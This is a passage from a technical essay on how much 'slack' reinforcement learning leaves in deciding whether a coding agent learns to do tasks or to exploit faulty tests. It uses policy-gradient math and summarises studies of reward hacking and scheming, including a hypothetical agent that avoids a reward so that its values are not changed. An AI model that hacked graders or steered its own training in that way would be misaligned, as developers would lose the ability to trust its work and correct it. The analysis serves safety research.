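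In the comments on the 2026 post, its author agreed that counting over the weights of a fixed architecture was a more reasonable starting point, but objected that selection can outweigh the count. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA strings that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution has produced legs in many lineages. The free energy formula is consistent with this objection, because a persistent advantage in loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in volume. The example doesn't show how soon that happens in training.

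The initialisation distribution is also a problematic choice for an agent like the one in the coding example, because RL usually starts from a pretrained model, not from random parameters. A motivation could fill a very large part of parameter space and still be rare among the networks that RL can easily reach from the pretrained model. The relevant volume would then be weighted by where pretraining tends to end, and none of these experiments measured that volume for any motivation.

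## Slack as the number of effective updates

An RL run starts from a pretrained model and stops after a fixed number of updates. Even if reward favours motivation B, the run may end before the model acquires it. The effective-update definition of slack compares the number of updates in the run with the number needed to move the model from one motivation to the other. A run with far fewer updates than it needs has a lot of slack.

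Updates differ in how much they contribute, so we need a unit. Let $q$ again be the probability that the agent acts on B, and $\theta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ the log-odds. An agent that goes from acting on B in 1% of episodes to acting on it in 99% moves $\theta$ from about $-4.6$ to $4.6$, a distance of 9.2 nats. Count an update as one effective update if it moves $\theta$ by the full gap $\Delta$, and as zero if it leaves $\theta$ where it was. The number of effective updates in a run is then

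$$U = \frac{\theta_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{start}}}{\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta = 0.002$, the agent needs about 4,600 effective updates to get from 1% to 99%. The rule that the optimiser follows determines how many of the 10,000 updates in the coding example are effective.

### Two rules, two counts

Suppose the optimiser knows the average reward of each motivation exactly, so there is no noise, and the learning rate is 1. Under the plain policy gradient, each update moves $\theta$ by the slope of the average reward, which is the average push derived earlier:

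$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

To count the updates, divide each small step in $\theta$ by the speed at that point and add up the results. Since $\frac{1}{q(1-q)} = 2 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$, the total is

$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_1}\left(2 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\Big[\,2\theta + e^{\theta} - e^{-\theta}\,\Big]_{\theta_0}^{\theta_1}.$$

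Between 1% and 99%, the bracket comes to $18.4 + 198.0 = 216.4$, and dividing by 0.002 gives about 108,000 updates. Almost 88% of them occur while $q$ is below 10% or above 90%, where $q(1-q)$ is small.

The natural policy gradient corrects for this slowness. It divides the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to a change in the parameter. For this policy the Fisher information is

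$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q),$$

so the two factors cancel and every update moves $\theta$ by $\Delta$. The count is simply $9.19/0.002$, or about 4,600 updates. In terms of $q$, the rule becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\Delta,$$

which is the replicator equation that biologists use for two competing types in a population too large for genetic drift to matter.

The starting point makes far more difference under the plain rule.

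| Initial share of episodes with B | Updates to reach 99%, plain rule | Updates to reach 99%, natural rule | Share after 10,000 updates, plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54,000 | 2,300 | 94% |
| 10% | 61,000 | 3,400 | 80% |
| 1% | 108,000 | 4,600 | 1.2% |
| 0.0001% | 500 million | 9,200 | 0.0001% |

With the same gap and run length, an agent that starts at 10% mostly acts on B by the end of the run, while one that starts at 1% has hardly changed. For the second agent, 10,000 plain updates amount to only 110 effective ones.

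The counts in the table are for a learning rate of 1. Doubling it halves every count, and there is no simple way to convert a real network's learning rate into a speed for $\theta$. The differences between rows, and between the two rules, are more informative than any single count.

### Which rule real training resembles

Neither rule exactly describes how developers train language models. The count from the plain rule also depends on how the network represents the choice. If the policy has a separate score for each motivation instead of one parameter for the difference, each update raises one score and lowers the other. The log-odds then move twice as fast, and the 108,000 updates become 54,000. The natural rule gives 4,600 updates with either representation.

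On this toy policy, Adam would fall between the plain and natural rules, because it rescales by the recent gradient size, which here is mostly noise and proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. An update at $q = 0.01$ therefore moves $\theta$ about a fifth as far as one at $q = 0.5$, compared with a twenty-fifth as far under the plain rule and just as far under the natural rule. In a large network, each parameter affects many behaviours at once, so this correction would be much less tidy.

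A common addition to RL matters more than the optimiser. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that RL started from. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, multiplied by a weight $1/\eta$. In the one-parameter policy, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is at

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \eta\Delta,$$

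and the agent won't go past this point however long the run lasts. With a weight of 0.01, $\eta$ is 100 and the limit on movement is 0.2 nats, so an agent that starts at 1% stops at about 1.2%. The penalty would have to be about fifty times weaker before the agent could reach 99%. A fixed reference is therefore a source of slack that more updates can't remove.

One way to avoid this limit is to reset the reference to the latest version of the model at intervals. Each round then adds another $\eta\Delta$ to the log-odds, as the natural rule does. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that algorithms with such resets can reach near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps governed by how often the starting model already produces optimal responses.

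They also prove that REINFORCE without resets can fail even when the starting model produces the optimal response at least a sixth of the time. In their example, training drives the probability of that response close to zero while average reward rises, and recovery then takes exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause.

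A three-way version of the coding example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent acts on A in 69% of episodes and earns 0.6, acts on B in 1% and earns 0.602, and gives up in the remaining 30% and earns nothing. REINFORCE changes each option's separate score by the option's probability times its advantage over the average reward of 0.42. The score for A rises by $0.69 \times 0.18 = 0.124$ and the score for B by only $0.01 \times 0.182 = 0.0018$. The log-odds of B relative to A fall by 0.12 in a single update, about sixty times as far as the natural rule would have raised them.

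The fall in B's share slows as the agent gives up less often, but continues for the rest of the run. By the time A accounts for 99% of episodes, after a little over 100 updates, B's share has dropped from 1% to about 0.2%. The agent still gives up sometimes, which keeps the average reward slightly below what A earns, so the score for A keeps rising faster than the score for B. After all 10,000 updates, B's share is about 0.02%, and getting it back to 1% would take tens of millions more updates. Training reinforced perseverance, and because the agent mostly persevered under A, it reinforced A too. The effect would disappear if perseverance were a separate skill that both motivations could use, and real networks share a great deal between behaviours. Still, an update can reduce the share of the motivation that earns more, and so count as less than zero effective updates.

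### A motivation that the agent never tries

In the last row of the table, the agent acts on B once in a million episodes. If it stays at that rate, it will act on B about ten times in the whole run of ten million episodes. Only 1% of tasks have faulty tests, so there is roughly a 90% chance that none of those ten attempts is on such a task. In that case the agent never receives the extra reward, so no update can reinforce B for earning it.

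The natural rule nevertheless gives a count of 9,200 updates, which would fit into the run. The count is this low because the rule divides by $q(1-q)$, here about one millionth. If an optimiser applied the rule to sampled episodes, a single attempt with B whose reward was one standard deviation above average would raise $\theta$ by about 300 nats, and one whose reward was one standard deviation below average would lower it by the same amount. The count describes an average over hypothetical runs that do not resemble any actual run.

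Huang and colleagues describe the same limit more generally. A policy that produces an optimal response with probability $\pi$ needs $1/\pi$ attempts on average to produce one.

Many current models probably finish RL without ever trying certain reward hacks that would have increased their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to the pretrained model's. If the grader penalizes a crude hack early in training, the model may also stop trying similar ones and never find a subtler version that would have worked. So the absence of hacking at the end of a run is weak evidence that hacking wouldn't have increased reward.

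Some experiments show how much the starting point matters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on two Qwen2.5 models in an environment where they could pass a check without solving the problem. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack from RL alone. The 7-billion-parameter model did so only after supervised training on data that included examples of hacking, but its hacking rate then peaked much higher, at about 96% of attempts. Its failure to hack without the examples evidently did not mean that reward favoured honest solutions.

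How soon a model learns a behaviour also depends on what the behaviour occurs alongside. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several biases that a model could exploit. Exploitation began as early as step 68 for one bias and as late as step 478 for another. It tended to start later for biases that overlapped less with doing the task well early in training. If a model's good answers already contain a feature, the model has many chances to learn that the feature raises the reward, whereas it has to come across an unrelated trick by accident.

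### What reduces the value of an update

Even when the agent does try both motivations, most runs contain fewer effective updates than their length suggests.

Developers usually lower the learning rate as a run goes on. If it falls steadily to zero, 10,000 updates move $\theta$ only as far as 5,000 would at the initial rate, which is barely enough to get from 1% to 99% under the natural rule. The last tenth of the run contributes about 1% of the total movement. Distinguishing episodes that a developer adds near the end may therefore do very little, even if there are many of them.

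Saturation has a larger effect under the plain rule. As the agent becomes nearly certain to act on one motivation, $q(1-q)$ shrinks and each update has less effect, which protects whichever motivation is ahead. An agent that acts on A in 99% of episodes is slow to leave A even if B earns more, and an agent at 99% B would be just as slow to return to A if the developer repaired the grader and reversed the gap.

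Clipping limits how far one batch can change the model. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains that it is meant to keep training stable when the optimiser makes several updates from the same batch of attempts. The clipped gradient equals the ordinary one on the first update, so clipping only reduces the value of later updates. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of which flaws in an AI judge a model exploits first, describes runs with limits of 0.2 and 0.28. Under the 0.28 limit, a batch stops pushing up a word fragment's probability once it has risen from 1% to 1.28%. This hardly affects an average push of 0.002 nats, but it can limit the large increase that would otherwise follow a rare success.

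Finally, many batches contain no comparison between the two motivations on tasks with faulty tests, where the comparison matters. With GRPO in groups of eight and $q = 0.01$, few groups on these tasks include any attempt with B, and only about 920 of the 10,000 updates would include at least one such group with both motivations. The formula for the average push already accounts for the other 9,080 updates, so subtracting them again would be a mistake. But because so few updates include the comparison, chance results in a few hundred groups can determine the outcome.

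### How much an episode can teach

Counting the information available to training also suggests that a long run may contain few effective updates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that policy-gradient methods learn only about one bit per episode, because each episode produces a single score, whereas supervised training can learn something from every token. In one of the paper's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which provided at most 320,000 bits. By the same estimate, the RL run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied about 5.3 million bits over 10,400 steps.

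Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If RL supplies so little information, a very small set should be able to store it. The smallest set tested had 3 million parameters, for a model with 8 billion, and RL worked as well with it as when training the full model. This fits the argument but doesn't directly measure how many bits RL supplies.

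On this estimate, the coding run would supply up to ten million bits, but almost all of them concern which tasks the agent solved. The expected evidence that motivation B earns 0.002 more than motivation A, rather than the same, is $R^2/2$ nats, where $R$ is the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole run. That is about 80 bits if the agent acts on B half the time throughout the run, and about 3 bits if it stays at 1%.

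*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that RL can change models quickly with so few bits because those bits all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to that task. On this view, RL can only move a model a short distance in a very precise direction, so the starting model must already succeed some of the time. The essay assumes that reward measures what the developer wants. That assumption fails in the coding example, and on tasks with faulty tests the same precision favours B.

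### A formula that fits trained transformers

The counts so far come from a policy with one parameter. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar calculation on small transformers trained on a fixed number of tasks, much as Carroll and colleagues did. One setting used the same kind of linear regression. In another, the transformer saw balls drawn from one of several urns and predicted the colour of the next ball. In the third, it classified items from labelled examples. In all three, it could either memorise the training tasks or learn a general method that also worked on new ones.

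Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of these two solutions. The weights come from the log-odds of memorising (M) against generalising (G) after $N$ updates:

$$\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss gap, or how much lower the training loss is with memorising. The factor $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is the effective number of samples. An ideal Bayesian learner would learn fully from every sample, so its evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. The loss of real networks falls ever more slowly during training, roughly as a power of $N$, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the returns diminish. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a run would have to be four times as long to supply twice the evidence. The constant $\gamma$ sets the overall scale and includes the effect of factors such as batch size.

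The last term is the simpler solution's head start. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexity of each solution by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. They raised each complexity to the power $\beta$, because a short program isn't always easy for a transformer to implement, and multiplied the difference between the two results by $\log 2$ to express it in nats. Unlike the complexity term in the free energy, this term doesn't grow with the amount of data.

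The natural rule is the special case of this formula with $\alpha = 0$, $\gamma = 1$, and a head start equal to the initial log-odds against B. After $N$ updates, the log-odds of B are then $N\Delta - 4.6$, as in the one-parameter policy.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's only free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to checkpoints from 11 training runs. They then used the formula to predict the transformers' outputs at other points in training and with other numbers of tasks. They repeated this for 72 maps, each covering many combinations of training length and number of tasks, with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes. In linear regression the mean $R^2$ was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the urn setting the mean rank correlation was also 0.97, and in classification the mean agreement was 0.92. These tests are much stronger than Carroll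 and colleagues' comparison of trends.

### When the crossover moves out of reach

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of updates at which memorising overtakes the general method:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The loss gap is in the denominator, so $N^*$ grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero. Diminishing returns make it grow faster. Halving the gap doubles $N^*$ when $\alpha = 0$ and quadruples it when $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\gamma$ still at 1, the coding agent that starts with 1% B reaches even odds after about 2,300 updates if $\alpha = 0$, but would need about 5.3 million if $\alpha = 0.5$. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for a choice between motivations, so the second figure only shows how sensitive the count is to $\alpha$.

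In the urn experiments, $N^*$ grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts. With more tasks, memorising becomes more complex and its loss advantage shrinks, and both delay the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that transformers trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards memorising, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that such transformers only become more general with training. This offers another explanation for the transformers that never switched in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues. They may have been moving towards a crossover far beyond the end of the run.

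The fit was worse late in training. A decaying learning rate brought the transformers closer to the predicted path at first, but its benefit faded, and the last two crossovers departed from the predicted times as progress towards memorising slowed. Wider networks had a smaller $\beta$, so they penalised complexity less and moved to memorising more readily. If the same held for motivations, larger models would have less slack in favour of simple motivations.

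There are several reasons not to apply the formula directly to a coding agent. It compares only two solutions, both of which the researchers could write down exactly, and the networks were small. Compressed size is also a rough measure of how complex a solution is for a transformer, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge. Most important, the transformers learned by predicting data rather than by earning reward, so every training sequence gave evidence about both solutions, whichever one the network was using. An RL agent gets evidence about B only when it acts on B, so $\Delta L$ would need a factor for how often that happens.

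### The same idea with reward

The closest equivalent in RL is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which forecasts reward hacking. It trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a loophole. In one version, a model could get full reward by writing its own test function that accepted a wrong solution. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to a few visible examples. The 325 runs varied in the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem, the learning rate and other settings.

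The simulator tracks log-odds rather than the network's parameters. For each problem, it stores the log-odds of a correct solution and of a hack, relative to every other outcome. At each step, it simulates a group of attempts, weights each by how its reward compares with the others in the group, and shifts the log-odds accordingly, with the shift scaled by the learning-rate schedule. A hack on one problem can also raise the odds of hacking on others, and the simulator learns the strength of these links from earlier runs. The links matter for exploration because an agent might learn to hack on a problem where it has never tried to.

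Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. They then used it to predict when at least half of the larger model's attempts would be hacks, under eight training set-ups that they hadn't used to fit it. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of each set-up.

A higher initial rate of hacking didn't reliably mean that hacking took over sooner. It did take over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem, probably because it was more likely to find a rare hack. Starting with easy problems had the same effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that this left the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions could compete with the hacks. Using the simulator, they designed four orderings that delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with ordinary ones. A developer can therefore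 change the number of effective updates in a run considerably just by reordering the data.

A correct solution and a successful hack earned the same reward in these experiments. Hacking became more common because it earned more than a failed attempt on problems that the model couldn't solve, so its advantage depended on the model's ability. The simulator also predicts behaviour, and a model could write a hack for more than one reason.

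Behaviour may not reveal how close a model is to changing. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score meant to measure how far a model has internalised the flawed reward it trains on. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score, and 20 steps later their hacking rate was 37%. Others already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score, and their rate was later only 25%. A developer who calculated $\theta$ from behaviour alone would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

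## Which definition predicts the goal a model learns

Forecasts of what a model will want often depend on a one-line argument: motivation B earns slightly more reward than motivation A, so training will produce B. Anyone who argues this way has assumed at least five things:

- At equal capability, an agent with B has a lower loss than an agent with A.
- The gap between them stands out from the noise in the updates.
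- The run is long enough for the gap to change the model.
- A doesn't occupy so much more of parameter space that it wins anyway.
- Training tries B at all.

The four definitions of slack cover different parts of this list. The noise definition concerns whether the gap can be distinguished from noise, the volume definition whether A wins by being more common, and the effective-update definition whether the run is long enough. The tolerance definition assumes B has the lower loss and concerns only whether A falls far enough behind to be ruled out. None of them was designed to cover exploration, although an agent that never tries B gets no effective updates from B's extra reward.

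If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 33% chance that all of them were true. In practice the premises overlap, since a rare motivation is both hard to discover and slow to reinforce. B can also emerge when a premise fails, perhaps because it was already the more common motivation before RL began. A failed premise removes one reason to expect B, but this is weaker evidence for A than a direct reason to expect A would be.

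### Lower loss as an explanation

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that agents trained by policy gradients probably won't care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent with B would make that choice whenever it met a faulty test.

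Turner replies to the one-line argument by saying that selecting for reward also selects for everything correlated with reward, just as rewarding a model for gold coins selects equally for a love of gold things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness itself.

A commenter objected that when one model has a lower loss than another, this is on the face of it a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it, despite possible complications in the shape of the loss. The commenter also pointed out that reward and task completion differ even in ordinary training, unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward. In the coding example, the faulty tests give the two goals different losses.

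Turner answered that a lower loss may explain why something should happen, but not what causes it to happen. In another discussion he compared people who rely on selection arguments to a gunsmith who knows a little evolutionary theory. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be far fitter than wolves without, so wolves will eventually develop rifles. Rifles would indeed make wolves fitter, but no series of mutations leads to them. He complained that such arguments draw enormous conclusions without considering how strong the selection is or how long training lasts.

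The one-parameter policy partly supports both sides. The average push towards B is $q(1-q)\Delta$, where $q$ is the share of episodes in which the agent acts on B. A lower loss for B makes this push positive through an ordinary causal mechanism, as the commenter would expect. But the size of the push also depends on $q$. If the agent acts on B once in a million episodes, the push is about a millionth of the gap $\Delta$.

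The commenter also asked why GPT-3 would have started to use the meanings of words instead of statistical associations if training only refines what a model already does. Turner replied that supervised learning provides exact gradients towards the desired output, and RL doesn't. This seems right, if incomplete, since an RL agent usually has to produce a behaviour before the grader can reward it.

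Some theorems guarantee that RL will find the best policy, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of each situation's value and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, the drug's value reaches the agent's current location, and the agent sets off to get it. A real agent that explored thoroughly enough to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

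Turner thought a sufficiently self-aware agent might even avoid a reward on purpose. Suppose past training has made an agent seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, and a maze contains a blueberry that gives 100. If the agent understands that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze. Another commenter found this combination of abilities odd, since an agent that can predict the update should also predict the larger reward and pursue it. He bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would get the blueberry. Neither reported an experiment.

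### A detectable gap that changes almost nothing

Premises about noise and run length sound alike, but one can hold without the other. Take the coding agent that starts by acting on B in 1% of episodes, and train it with the plain policy gradient at a learning rate of 1. At the start, each update moves the log-odds towards B by an average of

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.002 \approx 0.00002,$$

with a random spread of

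$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1000}} \approx 0.00094.$$

Over 10,000 updates, the average pushes add up to about 0.20 nats. The random spread increases only a hundredfold, to about 0.094 nats, so the signal is about twice the noise and the gap barely counts as detectable.

But a shift of 0.20 nats barely changes the agent's behavior. B's share grows slightly during the run, which makes later updates a little larger and brings the total to 0.22 nats. The log-odds rise from $-4.60$ to $-4.38$, and the share of episodes in which the agent acts on B rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. Allowing two standard deviations of noise in either direction, nearly all such runs would end between about 1.0% and 1.5%.

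A researcher who analysed every episode in the run could conclude with moderate confidence that B earns more than A. But the optimiser makes a small change after each batch, rather than switching to the better motivation once there is enough evidence. In this run, those changes are too small to matter.

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how reliably training moves the agent towards B, but not how far. Larger batches therefore wouldn't help. With 100,000 episodes per update instead of 1,000, the signal would be about 21 times the noise, but the agent would still end at 1.2%. The natural policy gradient, by contrast, would make the push larger without improving the ratio. If $q$ could be held at 1%, 10,000 natural updates would push the log-odds by 20 nats, with a random spread of about 9.5. That push is a hundred times larger, but the ratio is still about 2.1.

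### Five hard cases

The table shows what each definition predicts for a run of 10,000 updates with 1,000 episodes each. The effective-update column assumes the plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1. The symbol $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

| Case | Tolerance | Noise | Volume | Effective updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | either | no signal | whichever has more volume | starting odds remain |
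| Gap of 0.002, B in 1% of episodes | either, if $\varepsilon \ge 0.002$ | B, narrowly | B, unless A's $\lambda$ is lower by over 1,240 | A (B ends at 1.2%) |
| Gap of 0.002, B never tried | either, if $\varepsilon \ge 0.002$ | no signal | same as above | A |
| Gap of 0.00001, A's $\lambda$ lower by 50 | either, if $\varepsilon \ge 0.00001$ | no signal | A | starting odds remain |
| Gap of 0.002, mixed agent with B in 30% of episodes | any mixture, if $\varepsilon \ge 0.002$ | B | no clear forecast | B rises to 92% |

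The tolerance definition distinguishes A from B only if the tolerance is smaller than the difference in their losses, so it is of little use for predicting which goal a model learns.

The volume definition predicts poorly when B is rare or absent, because it treats every episode as evidence about both motivations, which is wrong for RL. But when there is no gap, it is the only definition that gives a reason for the starting odds.

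Counting effective updates gives the most plausible forecasts when B earns noticeably more. When the gap is zero or tiny, it implies only that the model will roughly keep its initial motivation, so we still need to know what that motivation was.

### Combining the definitions

Most of these ideas fit into one formula. Let $U$ be the number of effective updates. Under the plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, an update contributes $q(1-q)$ to $U$, so the formula still works when the gap is zero. The log-odds of B at the end of the run are then

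$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta_{\text{start}} + U\Delta \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{U}{n}}.$$

The starting log-odds $\theta_{\text{start}}$ include whatever favours one motivation before RL begins, such as volume and the effects of pretraining. The middle term is the total push from the gap. The last term is the typical size of the random error, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of reward and $n$ is the number of episodes per update. It comes from summing the variances of the individual pushes, each $\sigma^2 q(1-q)/n$.

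In the coding example, the signal reaches twice the noise after about 90 effective updates. Moving the log-odds by one nat takes 500, and bringing B from 1% to even odds takes about 2,300. The run that starts at 1% contains only about 110, which is enough for the signal to exceed twice the noise but far too few to move the log-odds by one nat.

The starting odds dominate when $U\Delta$ is small compared with $\theta_{\text{start}}$, which happens in short runs and with rare motivations or tiny gaps. The gap dominates in long runs where the agent often acts on both A and B. Noise decides the outcome only when the other two terms are small or nearly cancel. Since $q(1-q)$ is at most a quarter, this run has at most 2,500 effective updates, which limits the random spread to about 0.47 nats. A shift of that size would raise a probability of 50% to 62%, but it would hardly affect an agent that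 starts at 1%. With only ten episodes per update, the spread could be ten times as large, and noise might well decide between A and B.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes an argument of this form. It starts from the view that pretraining gives models mostly benign, human-like tendencies that involve little reasoning. To overcome these, reward hacking would have to encourage behaviour that strongly favours schemers, and the essay argues that current reward hacks mostly don't. In the formula, a hack contributes to the gap only if schemers earn more from it than other models do. The essay puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the 25% or so that its author might have guessed in 2022. It doesn't claim that this reasoning is very informative about vastly superhuman systems.

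Volume is harder to fit into the formula because we don't know how to convert it into the same units as the gap. Suppose A starts 806 nats ahead, which is what a difference of 50 in $\lambda$ amounts to after ten million examples, and the gap of 0.002 favours B. A Bayesian learner counts the gap once per episode, for a total of 20,000 nats, which is more than enough for B to overtake A. The natural rule at a learning rate of 1 counts it once per update, for a total of only 20 nats, so A stays ahead. The forecast therefore depends on which rule the real optimiser resembles more.

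With log-odds of $-806$, an RL agent would never act on B, so in RL a large disadvantage in volume may appear as a failure to explore.

### Loss against inductive bias

A similar disagreement about how to combine loss with other influences arose in the comments on Carlsmith's report. Turner objected to the habit of describing an algorithm in words, thinking of another that would get a lower loss, and concluding that training will favour the second. He thought loss constrains training much less tightly than this reasoning requires.

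Turner's evidence included knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the detailed predictions of a larger one. The small model can reach a substantially lower loss this way than through ordinary training, even if ordinary training continues until the model stops improving. Evidently, there are better parameter settings that ordinary training doesn't find. Turner also mentioned that developers often stop a run early to save compute.

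Both facts show that training can stop well short of the lowest possible loss. They are weaker evidence about A and B, because the excess loss may come from abilities the model lacks.

Another commenter defended the habit by arguing that training selects models on some combination of loss and inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others for reasons other than loss. We don't know how training weighs the two, the commenter said, but we can hold one fixed and study the other, for instance by asking which solution the biases favour among those with sufficiently low loss. Turner replied that we don't know that training selects on such a combination.

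Even if it does, this method can't settle the coding example by itself. If we consider only agents within 0.001 of the best average reward, B qualifies and A doesn't. If we allow 0.003, both qualify, and the method selects A if the biases favour it. To choose between 0.001 and 0.003, we would need to know how much slack there is, which is the quantity we want to find.

The same commenter distinguished doing well in training from thinking about how to do well. Training strongly pushes a model to do well, but an aligned model can do so without thinking about training. Carlsmith added that the extra time such thinking takes can even raise a model's loss. To show that B has the lower loss, one therefore has to show that a model scores higher by trying to score well than by trying to do the task, not just that training rewards high scores.

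In a separate comment, Carlsmith suggested that the strongest single argument against scheming may combine two claims: that gradient descent favors non-schemers because schemers have to do extra reasoning, and that training has little enough slack, and depends little enough on the path it takes, for gradient descent to produce the model it favors. He found both plausible but was less confident in them than the person he was answering. The premises listed above are useful here because low slack would strengthen this argument against schemers but make B more likely in the coding example.

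*Without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* describes evidence that would show the biases of gradient descent can override reward. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model can recognise red, then choose a training procedure that rewards it for approaching red objects. They would predict that the model will approach purple objects instead, because that goal is more natural for gradient descent, and check whether it does. The author would want many such results in different domains.

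This is a demanding test, because a model that approached purple objects would lose most of its reward. A bias far too weak to pass it could still determine which motivation a model learns when the candidates differ by 0.002. The maze experiment with extra copies of the dish is closer to the situation that matters for slack, because those agents lost only a little reward in training by pursuing the wrong goal.

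### A forecast with probabilities

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to reason about these influences together. In their model, a motivation gains influence over an AI's behaviour when the behaviour it causes leads training to select that motivation. They call a motivation fit if training selects strongly for it. To predict which motivation an AI will learn, they recommend starting with a prior over motivations and updating it according to how strongly training selects for each. They treat the result as a probability distribution from which training draws one sample, rather than predicting that the fittest motivation will win.

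Suppose three motivations start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the least likely of them is the fittest. If training raises its log-odds by 0.2 nats, its probability increases only to 12%, and predicting the fittest motivation would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. If training raises its log-odds by 5 nats instead, its probability increases to 94%, and the same prediction would usually be right. When Turner complains about the strength of selection and the commenter defends lower loss, they disagree mainly about the number of nats.

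Developers can also add nats by choosing between finished models. Turner estimated that training 12 models with different random seeds and selecting one provides less than four bits of selection. The maximum is $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits, or 2.5 nats, which is more than ten times the 0.22 nats that the plain policy gradient supplied over 10,000 updates. If each run had a 1% chance of producing an agent with B, there would be an 11% chance that at least one of the 12 agents had B, and the developer might choose that agent for its higher score.

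### Where the combined formula breaks down

We can't estimate the formula's starting odds, gap and effective updates separately and then add them up, because $U$ depends on the model at each point in the run. The same 10,000 plain updates contain about 110 effective ones if the agent starts at 1% B, 1,340 if it starts at 50%, and 1,650 if it starts at 30%. The agent that starts at 30% gets the most because it spends more of the run near even odds. The gap also changes during the run, because an agent that learns to solve more tasks honestly has less to gain from hacking them.

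The path of training can also make the outcome the opposite of what the formula predicts. In the three-way version of the coding example, where the agent sometimes gave up, B's share fell even though B had the highest reward. A formula that compares only A and B would have predicted a slow rise. Earlier training also matters, as it did for Brown and Young's agents. We could apply the formula to each stage separately, but we would then need to know which goal the model had learned by the end of each stage.

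The most awkward assumption is that the agent acts on either A or B. *Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that capable agents will have several values, perhaps including a weak secondary desire for reward. "A 1% chance of B" could then mean that one run in a hundred produces an agent devoted to B, or that every run produces an agent that acts on B in 1% of episodes. A probability distribution over finished models describes the first situation, and the one-parameter policy describes the second.

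Two agents that act on B equally often can also gain very different rewards and behave very differently in a new environment. An agent that acts on B at random in 1% of episodes rarely does so on a task with faulty tests, so it gains only 0.00002 in average reward. An agent that acts on B only when it notices a faulty test also does so in 1% of episodes, since 1% of tasks have one, but it gains the full 0.002. If a developer moved both agents to an environment where every task had faulty tests, the first would still exploit about 1% of them, and the second would exploit them all.

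## How slack could be estimated in a real training run

A developer who controls a run could measure most of the inputs to the combined formula: the gap, the noise, the number of effective updates and the starting odds. Most of the measurements start with two models that are as alike as possible, except that one has motivation A and the other has motivation B. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on a production model, so the costs below are estimates for the coding example.

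### Measuring the gap

The quickest way to get two such models is to prompt a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through the run, in two ways. One prompt instructs the agent to do what the user asked, and the other instructs it to score as high as it can on the grader. Both agents have the same weights, so they should have similar abilities. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on examples of each motivation takes longer, but it produces two different sets of weights, which are needed for some later measurements.

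The developer then runs both agents on real training episodes, with the faulty tests left in, and compares their average rewards. The number of episodes needed to detect a gap of 0.002 at two standard errors depends on how the developer compares the agents.

| Comparison | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|
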